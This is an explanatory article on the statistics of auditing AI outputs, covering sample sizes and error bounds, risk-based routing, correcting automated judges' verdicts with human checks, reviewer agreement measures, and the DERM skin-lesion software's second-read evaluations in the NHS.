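Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter, which would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate were 25%. That suits the problem they mainly worry about, a widespread loss of understanding. A quarter without failures would not prove that understanding was good, because the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 16% at 95% confidence, so roughly one piece of work in six could be something nobody understands. They accept that 17 random audits are weak against lower failure rates and want auditors to follow signs of risk there. They would still choose some audits at random so that trends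 are meaningful.

Auditors also learn little from an alarm about the size of a problem. If 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of including at least one failure, so finding one is unsurprising. Finding only one would be a fairly good result if 25% would fail, because auditors should then expect about four.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

None of the formulas above contains the total number of outputs. A random sample of 200 claims is 10% of 2,000 claims but only 1% of 20,000, yet if four of the 200 are errors, the interval is practically the same in both cases. Waymo makes a similar point with an exam that 10 of the 20 pupils in a class fail. The uncertainty is almost the same whether the class is compared with a district of 1,000 pupils or a state of 100,000 with the same failure rate as the district, because nearly all of it comes from the 20 pupils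 in the class.

Many organisations nevertheless set a percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership gives 5%, 10% and 20% as the usual starting points for auditing AI decisions, but argues that none of them means much without considering the decision at stake. Medical researchers use similar figures. In *Status and epidemiological characteristics of high-risk human papillomavirus infection in multiple centers*, a study in Shenyang, China, experts rechecked 20% of positive cervical smears and 5–10% of negative ones.

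The next table applies the three percentages to systems of different sizes. Each cell gives the number of weekly checks and the upper bound on serious errors after a week in which reviewers find none.

| Cases a week | 5% rule | 10% rule | 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 checks, 26% | 20 checks, 14% | 40 checks, 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 100 checks, 3.0% | 200 checks, 1.5% | 400 checks, 0.75% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 checks, 0.30% | 2,000 checks, 0.15% | 4,000 checks, 0.07% |

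Under the 10% rule, if a week's checks find no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be as high as 14% in a small office and 0.15% in a large company. Only one of the nine combinations brings this upper limit below 0.1% in a week. To reach 0.1% in four weeks, an organisation needs about 750 checks a week, which is under 4% of a weekly caseload of 20,000 but nearly 38% of a caseload of 2,000. An organisation with 200 cases a week would need 15 weeks even if it checked every case.

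The percentage does matter when the sample is a large part of the whole. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. Silence from 99% of residents is much better evidence that there were none than silence from 10%. But a high percentage only helps with conclusions about that set of cases. If the expense company reads all 2,000 claims in a week and finds no serious error, it knows there were none that week. As evidence about next week, those claims are still only a sample of 2,000, and the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 0.15%, or three a week.

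Checking a fixed percentage of outputs helps limit how many errors could remain hidden in a batch. Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of a week's claims and find no serious error. If the batch contained 28 serious errors, the probability that all of them fell in the unread nine-tenths would be about 0.9^28, or 5%, whether the batch held 2,000 claims or 20,000. At about the same probability, a clean 5% sample could miss 58 serious errors, and a clean 20% sample could miss 13. An organisation that cares about total harm therefore has a reason to check more outputs as it grows, because the same error rate hurts more people. It should still decide whether 28 hidden errors are acceptable before it settles on 10%.

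### The 10% rule for cervical smears

For decades, American laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancerous or precancerous cells have had to recheck some of their negative results. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require a second qualified person to review at least 10% of the cases that the first reader called negative. The laboratory must select these cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It cannot report the results of the selected cases until the second review is finished.

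A 10% random review is a poor way to catch missed abnormalities. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) reports on three kinds of check applied to 6,135 smears over a year. The first readers had found only 71.3% of the abnormal smears. A random review of 10% of negative smears found seven that they had missed. A review of negative smears from higher-risk patients found 32, and a quick look at every smear before the normal reading found 132. The quick look took twice as much time as the 10% review and found nearly 19 times as many errors, but about a third of the abnormalities it flagged were false alarms.

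As with the 10% gate on expense claims, most of that difference arises because a 10% review covers only a tenth of the cases. Even a perfect one would probably have found only about 13 of those 132. British laboratories acted on this early. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were giving every negative smear a rapid second look, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme.

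Reviewing a small sample may catch few errors in total and still give a useful estimate of how many there are. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) reports rechecks of 3,067 smears that a Brazilian laboratory had called negative. A 60-second look at every slide, followed by a full examination of the suspicious ones, found 77 abnormal smears. A slower review of 370 slides found 22. Utagawa and colleagues judged the smaller review inefficient, which is fair if the aim is to find as many errors as possible. But the slower review found abnormalities in 5.9% of its slides, against 2.5% for the quick look. It also found four of the more dangerous high-grade lesions, while the quick look at all 3,067 slides found five. If the 370 slides were a fair sample, the quick look must have missed many abnormalities, and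 the slower review gave a better estimate of how many the laboratory had overlooked.

Even a careful second reading can give a badly wrong estimate of how many cases the first one missed. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) notes that most American laboratories, using rechecking, report finding well over 95% of abnormal smears, while the figure in large blinded studies is around 80%. The paper attributes the gap to second readers also missing abnormalities, citing earlier research in which rechecking caught only 30% of missed abnormalities at the mildest grade and none at higher grades.

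Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal smears and misses 200. If second readers recheck every negative slide but catch only 30% of the misses, they find 60. The laboratory appears to have found 800 of 860 abnormal smears, or 93%, when it found 80%. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around the 93% but would not correct the overestimate.

### When errors share a cause

The binomial model is based on independent errors, but software often makes the same mistake repeatedly. One faulty rule can cause errors in every claim it applies to. Checking related claims therefore provides less information than checking the same number of unrelated ones.

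Suppose reviewers save time by picking 20 employees at random and reading ten claims from each. If the system has the wrong travel allowance for one of those employees, all ten of that person's claims may be wrong together. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated checks that would be equally informative:

**Effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of checked outputs in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors are correlated within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if a group's outputs are always all right or all wrong. With 200 claims in groups of ten, a ρ of 0.5 gives an effective sample of about 36. If reviewers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 8%, compared with 1.5% for 200 unrelated claims. If ρ is 1, checking all 200 claims gives no more information than checking one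 claim from each of 20 employees.

The same problem could affect comprehension audits. The calculation by Bodkin and colleagues assumes that failures are independent, but people on the same team share habits and deadlines. If the 17 audits covered only five teams, and each team either understood all its work or none of it, the chance of finding a 25% failure rate would fall from 99% to 76%.

Drawing individual claims at random from the whole week avoids the problem for that week. Even if one faulty rule caused every error, each wrong claim would still have a one-in-ten chance of being included in a 10% sample. The problem returns when the company uses those claims to predict other weeks, because a fault may cause no errors until a certain kind of claim arrives.

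Suppose all the serious errors come from a rule that mishandles invoices for a quarterly conference. The average is still two a week, but all 26 of the quarter's errors arrive in one week. If reviewers read 200 random claims a week for four weeks, they have about a 29% chance of seeing a serious error, compared with 55% if the errors were evenly spread. Reading all 8,000 claims from those four weeks would raise the chance only to 31%, because the conference probably falls in some other week. Spreading the same 800 checks over the whole quarter, at about 62 a week, would raise it to 56%.

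## Which outputs to check

The calculations so far mostly assumed that every output was equally likely to be reviewed. Few organisations want to work that way for long, because reviewers catch more errors if they concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. As before, the calculations below assume that reviewers recognise every error they read, unless a catch rate is given.

### Sampling to measure and routing to catch

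A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the company splits the outputs into groups, called strata, such as large and small claims, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. Risk-weighted sampling gives an output a higher chance of selection if an error is more likely or would do more harm, but no output's chance is zero. With all three methods, the company knows each output's chance of selection, so it can use the checked outputs to estimate the error rate among all outputs.

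In routing, the company sends a reviewer every output that meets some condition, such as a low confidence score or a large payment, rather than a random sample. Routing is meant to catch errors and, as with escalation, the results describe only the outputs that met the condition.

Companies misjudge the overall error rate when they pool the two kinds of check. Suppose software flags 200 of the week's 2,000 expense claims as doubtful. Reviewers check all 200 and find 20 wrong. They also check a random 100 of the other 1,800 and find one wrong. Pooling the results gives 21 errors in 300 claims, or 7%. This is far too high as an estimate for all 2,000, because flagged claims make up a tenth of all claims but two-thirds of those checked.

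The remedy is to weight each checked claim by the inverse of its selection probability. Flagged claims were certain to be checked, so each counts once. The other claims each had a 1 in 18 chance of being checked, so each one that was checked counts 18 times.

| | Claims | Checked | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 100 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
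| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 21 | | 38 |

The weighted estimate is 38 errors in 2,000 claims, or 1.9%, close to the true 2%.

The estimate is also fragile, because nearly half of those 38 errors are extrapolated from a single claim. If reviewers had drawn a different 100 and found no errors, the estimate would have been 1.0%, and with two errors it would have been 2.8%. The upper bound on the error rate among unflagged claims is 4.7%, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.2%. A simple random sample of 300 claims with six errors would have given an upper bound of 3.9%. Routing found 21 errors where the random sample would have found about six, but it measured the system's error rate less precisely.

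A company that only wanted to measure the error rate would check fewer of the flagged claims. Under a standard rule called Neyman allocation, each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. If 10% of flagged claims and 1.1% of the others are wrong, about 72 of the 300 checks would go to flagged claims and 228 to the rest.

Suppose the company instead stops checking unflagged claims altogether. Their selection probability is now zero, so no weighting can account for them. Reviewers still find 20 errors a week, but the system could be making 20 errors or 200. If the flagging software deteriorated, reviewers would find fewer errors among the flagged claims, and the system would seem to be improving. The company therefore has to keep checking some unflagged claims at random for as long as it wants to know the system's error rate. Ten such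 checks would be too few, because each error found would count as 180, and the estimated error rate would be either 1% or at least 10%.

### Small groups

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a foreign office submits 5% of the company's claims. A random sample of 200 claims will include about ten from that office. If all ten are correct, the upper bound on the office's error rate is still 26%.

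Suppose the office's true error rate is 10%, perhaps because the system misreads its receipts. The office then accounts for ten of the company's 40 weekly errors, but a sample of ten of its claims would contain no errors in about one week in three.

Stratified sampling helps, with little loss of precision in the overall estimate. If reviewers read 50 of the office's claims and 150 of everyone else's, and find no errors in the office's claims, the upper bound on the office's error rate falls to 5.8%. Each sampled office claim then counts as two claims in the overall estimate, and each of the others as 12.7. If both groups had a 2% error rate, the standard error of the overall rate would rise only from 0.99 to 1.09 percentage points.

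A company can't do this for every group. At 50 checks each, 20 such offices would need 1,000 checks a week, half of all claims. To get an office's upper bound below 3%, reviewers would need 99 clean checks. That is nearly all of the office's claims for a week, or ten weeks of checks at the original rate. The company therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter most, and it will learn about the others slowly.

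### Routing by confidence

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, and a person can then check the outputs with low scores. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested how much review 16 AI systems would need if people checked only their less confident answers.

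The systems audited patient records. One question, for example, was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with a confidence percentage. The study had reference answers for all 750 cases. In the main comparison, the target was for 76% of cases to end with the right answer after any human review. The test went as follows:

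1. The researchers ran each system on every case and recorded its answer, its confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. They split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half, each with 375 cases.
3. On the development half, they tried different confidence thresholds. A case at or above the threshold went through automatically, and a case below it went to a person.
4. They chose the threshold that needed the least review while getting at least 81% of cases right, five points above the target.
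5. They froze that threshold and applied it to the held-out half.
6. They calculated a 95% lower bound on the share of cases that would end up right. The system qualified only if this bound was at least 76%.

The overall share of right answers, R, combines the two routes:

**R = c × a + (1 − c) × h**

Here c is the share of cases that go through automatically, a is the share of those that the system gets right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

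The five-point margin is included because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases probably does so partly by luck. Across 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95% of the frozen thresholds passed with the margin and only 46% without it.

For the lower bound, the researchers replaced *a*, the accuracy on the cases the system kept, with the lowest value that the held-out cases supported at 95% confidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review. The published figures imply that it kept 264 cases and got 221 of them right, or 83.7%, with a lower bound of 79.5%. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of reviewed cases right. The overall lower bound was 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90%, or 82.6%, and the system qualified.

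Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy as Sonnet 5 on the development half (72.8% against 72.5%). But it had to send 39.2% of cases to review, a third more than Sonnet 5, because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet 5 scores the right one higher about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones.

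GLM-5.2's result shows why the held-out test matters. It got an estimated 76.2% of cases right overall, just above the target, but failed because its lower bound, 72.5%, was below the target. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, so even perfect reviewers would have added only about one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, which left so few possible thresholds that it could qualify only by sending every case to a person.

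### What the result owes to the reviewers

No one reviewed any cases in this study. The 90% success rate is an assumption, and the comparison between systems depends heavily on it. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure with other values:

| Reviewed cases that people get right | Review needed by Claude Sonnet 5 | Review needed by GPT-5.4 | Systems that send every case to review |
|---|---|---|---|
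| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 of 16 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 of 16 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 of 16 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 0 of 16 |

The ten-point gap between the two systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers and grows to 27 points with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time on every case is probably generous, since the cases that reach them are the ones that were hardest for the system and may also be hard for people. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that review success may vary with the threshold. They also report the lowest review success at which each system would still qualify with its chosen threshold. This was 68% for Sonnet 5, well below the assumed 90%, but 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

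Stated confidence was not clearly the best signal, either. The researchers also tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever its confidence, and applied a confidence threshold only to the rest. This needed slightly less review on average than using confidence alone, 48.9% of cases against 53.0%, because indeterminate answers were right only about half the time. The researchers had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time. The expense company might similarly find that "foreign currency" or "handwritten receipt" predicts errors as well as anything the system reports about itself, and it could use both kinds of signal.

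Having people review more outputs can increase errors. Suppose that staff who decide expense claims from scratch get 97% right. If they take over the 200 flagged claims, errors among those fall from 20 to six. If they also take over the other 1,800, errors among those rise from 20 to 54, because the system is more accurate than they are on those claims.

### Adding an automated judge

An automated judge, such as Recidiviz's grader, is a second AI model that grades every output. It can read all 2,000 expense claims in a week, but its verdicts don't measure the error rate. Suppose 40 of the claims (2%) are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 32 wrong claims and 98 correct ones, a total of 130, which implies an error rate of 6.5%.

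*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For estimating an average, the method reduces to what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. People check a random sample of outputs, and the company measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest.

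Let f be 1 if the judge marks an output wrong and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the human verdict. People have read n outputs, and only the judge has read another U. Then:

**Estimate = (average of f over the U outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs)**

**Variance = Var(f) ÷ U + Var(f − Y) ÷ n**

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the labelled outputs are a fair sample and, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, the judge's verdicts are independent of them. A company that adjusts its judge until it agrees with 200 human verdicts therefore needs new human verdicts for the correction.

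Suppose people check a random 200 of the 2,000 claims and find four wrong. On the same 200, a fairly good judge marks five wrong, made up of three of the four real errors and two correct claims. On the other 1,800, it marks 45 wrong, or 2.5%. The judge's rate on the sample was 0.5 percentage points too high (5/200 instead of 4/200), so the estimated error rate is 2.5% − 0.5% = 2.0%.

The variance of f over the unread claims is 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0244, and dividing by 1,800 gives 0.0000135. In the sample, f and Y differ on three claims, so the variance of f − Y is about 0.0150, and dividing by 200 gives 0.0000749. These sum to 0.0000884, whose square root gives a standard error of 0.94 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would have given a standard error of 0.99 percentage points. So 1,800 judgements from a model that caught three of the four errors improved precision about as much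 as 22 more human checks would have.

The company can do better by giving the judge less influence. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning weight, λ (lambda):

**Estimate = (average of Y over n) + λ × (average of f over U − average of f over n)**

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is Cov(Y, f) ÷ ((1 + n/U) × Var(f)), which here is 0.54. The standard error falls to 0.77 points, as if people had checked 331 claims instead of 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method does better than the tuned version in large samples. In the paper's simulations of 2,000 outputs with up to 200 human labels, tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than untuned ones.

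These figures are only rough when reviewers have found just four errors, because λ then depends on a handful of claims. The plus-or-minus interval is also unreliable with so few errors. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on a log-odds scale, which keeps the lower end above zero. On that scale, the tuned interval is 0.9% to 4.2%, and the interval from human verdicts alone is 0.8% to 5.2%.

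### When a judge saves human checks

The table applies the formulas to three judges. The last two columns show how many human checks would give the same precision as 200 checks combined with the judge.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 75% of errors, 1% false alarms | 98.5% | 222 | 331 |
| Catches 80% of errors, 5% false alarms | 94.7% | 68 | 239 |
| Approves every claim | 98.0% | 200 | 200 |

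Without tuning, adding the judge with 5% false alarms makes 200 human checks only as informative as 68 without it, even though the judge agrees with people on nearly 95% of claims. When errors are rare, even a small share of false alarms can outnumber the real errors. The judge that approves everything agrees with people 98% of the time but contributes nothing, so high agreement is no reason to trust a judge.

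How much a judge can reduce human checking depends on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the true ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), however many outputs it grades. They also proved that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system gets its own task right. The expense system is right on 98% of claims, so a judge would have to be right on more than 98% of them before it could cut human checking by more than half.

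In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the limit is a theorem and applies equally to new ones. A judge can exceed this limit only if it is more accurate than the system it grades. That is possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where the company has enough data to train a specialised judge. The proof also assumes that people label a simple random sample, but Dorner and colleagues found that stratifying the sample rarely raised the gain above two either.

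### How wrong judges are

Recent measurements give little reason to use a judge's verdicts uncorrected. Chen and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predict which of two chatbot answers users had preferred. The judges agreed with users 64–82% of the time when users had preferred Claude Opus 4, but only 44–74% of the time when users had preferred its rival. In three of the six pairings of judge and rival, the interval from raw verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned method came close to its stated reliability in all six pairings. Judges may do better on expense claims, since preferences are partly a matter of taste.

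Some teams correct a judge with its known error rates instead. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, is:

**Error rate = (share marked wrong − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

For the judge that marks 6.5% of claims wrong, this gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. Measuring the judge's error rates once is not enough, because small changes in them can distort the estimate. If the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% and nobody updates the formula, the estimate rises from 2% to 3.3%.

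*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which system's work it is grading. The study scores judges from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar drop, so favouritism within a model family can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison, applying the same correction for judge error to two systems gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. A company that replaces its decision system should therefore collect new human verdicts before relying on the old judge.

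The examples in a judge's instructions can also distort its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" examples and kept the graded answers the same. Using mostly "yes" examples inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while using equally many more "no" examples left the judge close to human opinion. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge was still unreliable on individual answers. An expense company could easily end up with mostly "yes" examples by taking them from its own records, where 98% of decisions are correct.

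Other biases affect particular groups of outputs, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes adjusting a judge's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy within many such groups at once. In tests on pairs of competing answers, this reduced the biases and improved the judge's predictions. The adjustment still has to be learned from human verdicts, so small groups remain a problem. Ten checked claims from a foreign office, for example, give little evidence of how well the judge grades that office's claims.

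### Letting the judge choose what people read

A judge that adds little to a random sample may be much more useful for choosing which outputs people review. For example, the judge that catches 80% of errors flags 130 claims a week. If reviewers have time for 200 claims, they could read all 130 flagged claims, which contain 32 errors, and a random 70 of the 1,870 that the judge passed. A simple random sample of 200 claims would contain about four errors.

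The company can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each of the 70 claims to represent about 27. Chen and colleagues use the same inverse weights in a general formula for combining a judge with human checks when some outputs are more likely to be checked than others. After one week, the estimate is poor. About three times in four, the 70 claims contain no errors, and the upper bound on the overall rate is then about 5.5%, compared with 4.5% for a random 200 with four errors. After ten weeks of typical results, the upper bound is about 2.6% under either plan, but reviewers would have found about 323 errors by routing and 40 by random sampling.

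This plan's biggest drawback is how long it takes to measure serious errors. Reviewers might well catch more of them among the flagged claims, but the company also needs to know how many the judge lets through. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the passed claims are seriously wrong, reviewers still have to check about 3,000 of them at random and find no serious errors, which takes 43 weeks at 70 checks a week.

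## When the reviewer and the system disagree

The estimates so far depend on the reviewer always being right. A check measures the agreement rate, which is the share of checked outputs that the reviewer would have decided the same way. This can be higher or lower than the share that are correct.

In the expense company's shadow run, staff and the system agreed on 96% of the 2,000 claims a week and disagreed on the other 80. Staff were wrong on about half of those 80. If staff and the system never make the same mistake, the system is right on about 98% of claims, so the agreement rate understates its accuracy. Shared mistakes, such as a common misreading of the travel policy, have the opposite effect because they count as agreement.

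### What to compare a decision with

The company needs a standard for deciding whether the reviewer or the system is right. Using a single reviewer is cheapest, but that person's mistakes and habits become part of the measured error rate. A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes but costs several times as much, and people who trained together may still make the same mistake. Anyone can check a verdict against a written rule, such as a price limit for hotels, but written rules don't resolve whether a client dinner was "reasonable".

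A later outcome, such as a biopsy or a successful appeal, is often the best evidence because it depends less on the original reviewer's opinion. But it arrives late, and only for some cases. An employee may appeal if the system wrongly refuses a claim but almost certainly won't if it pays too much, so the company would learn next to nothing about wrong payments from appeals.

Medical researchers often have to mix standards. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, reviewed the evidence on skin cancer software for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use. They accepted biopsy results where these existed, and the opinion of specialists or panels for the other lesions.

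The mixture can greatly change the result. DERM is software from the London company Skin Analytics that assesses magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that it recognised as benign 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. Doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them, so much of the gap probably comes from harder cases. A hospital that saw only one of these percentages would still misjudge how often DERM spares a healthy patient an appointment.

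### Allowing for chance

Suppose a reviewer decides 200 expense claims without seeing the system's answers. If the reviewer and the system each approve most of the claims, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System approves | 176 | 4 | 180 |
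| System refuses | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The reviewer and the system agree on 192 of the 200 claims, or 96%. Each approves 90% of claims, so if they had decided at random in those proportions, they would both have approved 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both refused 1% (0.1 × 0.1), agreeing on 82% by chance.

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A reviewer who approved all 200 claims without opening them would agree with the system 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

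The table also shows that the reviewer and the system disagree on a fifth of refusals but only 2% of approvals, a difference not visible in either summary figure. The reviewer would have approved four of the 20 claims that the system refused.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the system and the reviewer each refused half of all claims, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92, so the company should be careful about comparing offices with different refusal rates. Kappa also does not measure correctness, since shared mistakes raise it just as they raise plain agreement.

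### Targets that a perfect system would miss

Suppose the company will reduce human review once the system agrees with reviewers on 98% of claims, and reviewers get 97% right when they decide claims from scratch. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would agree with each other about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A system that never made a mistake would agree with a reviewer 97% of the time and fail the test. A system could reach 98% only by making some of the same mistakes as the reviewer.

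The company should therefore have pairs of reviewers decide the same claims independently before it sets a target. A system can agree with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other, either because it is more accurate than they are or because it has learned one reviewer's habits. The agreement rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

In medicine, a system that is always right can still often disagree with its human reviewers. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung et al., 2026) compared diagnoses with biopsy results for 318 lesions at an NHS trust in north-west England. Dermatologists had named the exact condition for 61.6% of the lesions, so software that matched every biopsy would have agreed with them on only 61.6%. DERM, the AI system in the study, named the exact condition for 28.6%, but this is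 a poor test of the system because it reports the most dangerous condition it cannot rule out rather than the most likely one.

### Second opinions on disagreements only

Organisations often ask a senior person to settle disagreements and then recalculate the system's score. If the adjudicator sees nothing else, the score can only rise. In the expense company's case it becomes:

**Adjusted score = 96% + 4% × s**

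Here s is the share of disagreements that the adjudicator decides in the system's favour, so it can't be negative. An adjudicator who sides with the system on 40 of the 80 disputed claims raises the score to 98%. Deciding each disputed claim by coin toss would, on average, produce the same score.

The adjusted score would be right if the adjudicator were right and all the agreed decisions were correct. But suppose staff and the system misread the travel policy in the same way, and so get another 20 claims a week wrong. The system then makes 60 errors and is right on 97% of claims, but the adjusted score is still 98% because nobody reopens the 1,920 claims on which they agreed.

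Blind review of a random subset corrects this. The company mixes the 80 disputed claims with a random 200 of the agreed ones and hides both earlier verdicts from the adjudicator, who would have little reason to look hard at a claim if two others were known to have agreed on it. The 200 will contain about two of the 20 shared mistakes. Each of the 200 represents 9.6 agreed claims, so those two add about 19 errors to the estimate. In roughly one week in eight, the 200 will contain no shared mistakes, so the company would have to repeat the exercise before trusting the result.

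### DERM and its second read

DERM is an unusually well-documented case of this problem. A GP refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, and a photographer or healthcare assistant photographs it. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist reviews the case. In DERM's early NHS deployments, a consultant dermatologist also gave a "second read" to every case DERM would have discharged, and sent any doubtful ones to the hospital. This review gate covered only one kind of output and was not blind, because the consultant knew DERM had called each case benign.

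NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the UK health department commissioned, covers four English sites. Second readers overturned 754 of DERM's discharges, or 36%, which implies about 2,090 discharges in all. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of these patients. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads.

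| Standard | DERM discharges that count as wrong | Share of about 2,090 |
|---|---|---|
| The second reader overturned it | 754 | 36% |
| The hospital dermatologist did not discharge the patient either | 447 | 21% |
| The patient turned out to have cancer | 7 | 0.3% |

DERM's error rate is 36% judged by the second readers' opinions, but 0.3% judged by the cancers found. The 36% is too high, since second readers often send a patient on only because a photograph isn't enough to rule out cancer. The 0.3% is a minimum, because hospital dermatologists looked at the 754 overturned cases but not at the 1,340 or so that DERM and the second reader had both cleared. A cancer that both missed would be discovered only if the patient came back.

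The evaluation found no evidence of wrong discharges among patients who returned within six months, but six months is a short wait. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023), an earlier paper on DERM, mentions four lesions that came through the Birmingham service twice and were found to be cancerous the second time. Only one had returned within six months. DERM had not discharged any of the four, but their timing shows that a six-month window could leave out many missed cancers. The paper also points out that patients may return through a different clinic.

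Earnshaw and colleagues found a higher rate of missed cancers, though in a smaller sample. In the first three months that their trust used DERM, starting in November 2024, dermatologists reviewed 311 cases for which the software had suggested a diagnosis before any clinic visit, and sent 80 to clinic. Four of these patients had cancers that DERM had called benign. That is one in 78 reviewed cases, compared with about one in 300 in the four-site evaluation. With so few cancers, the true gap could be much smaller, but Earnshaw and colleagues warned, based on this result, that removing human review may be premature.

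### Two versions of the software

Thomas and colleagues studied two hospital services that changed from one version of DERM to another in April 2022, and reached the opposite conclusion. Three of the six authors worked for Skin Analytics, and the other three were its clinical advisers. Five of the six had received shares or share options. The company also funded the study, helped design and analyse it, and took part in the decision to publish.

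| Version and hospital | Cases DERM would discharge | Second reader overturned | Hospital then discharged | Cancers among overturned cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |

The number of cancers fell from 12 with version A to none with version B, yet second readers overturned slightly more of version B's discharges. Their disagreement rate evidently reflected their own caution more than the quality of the software. A hospital that kept the second read until disagreement fell might have kept it indefinitely. A fall would also have been ambiguous, because it could mean only that second readers had come to trust the software. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests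 tracking disagreement over time for that reason, as a possible sign of automation bias.

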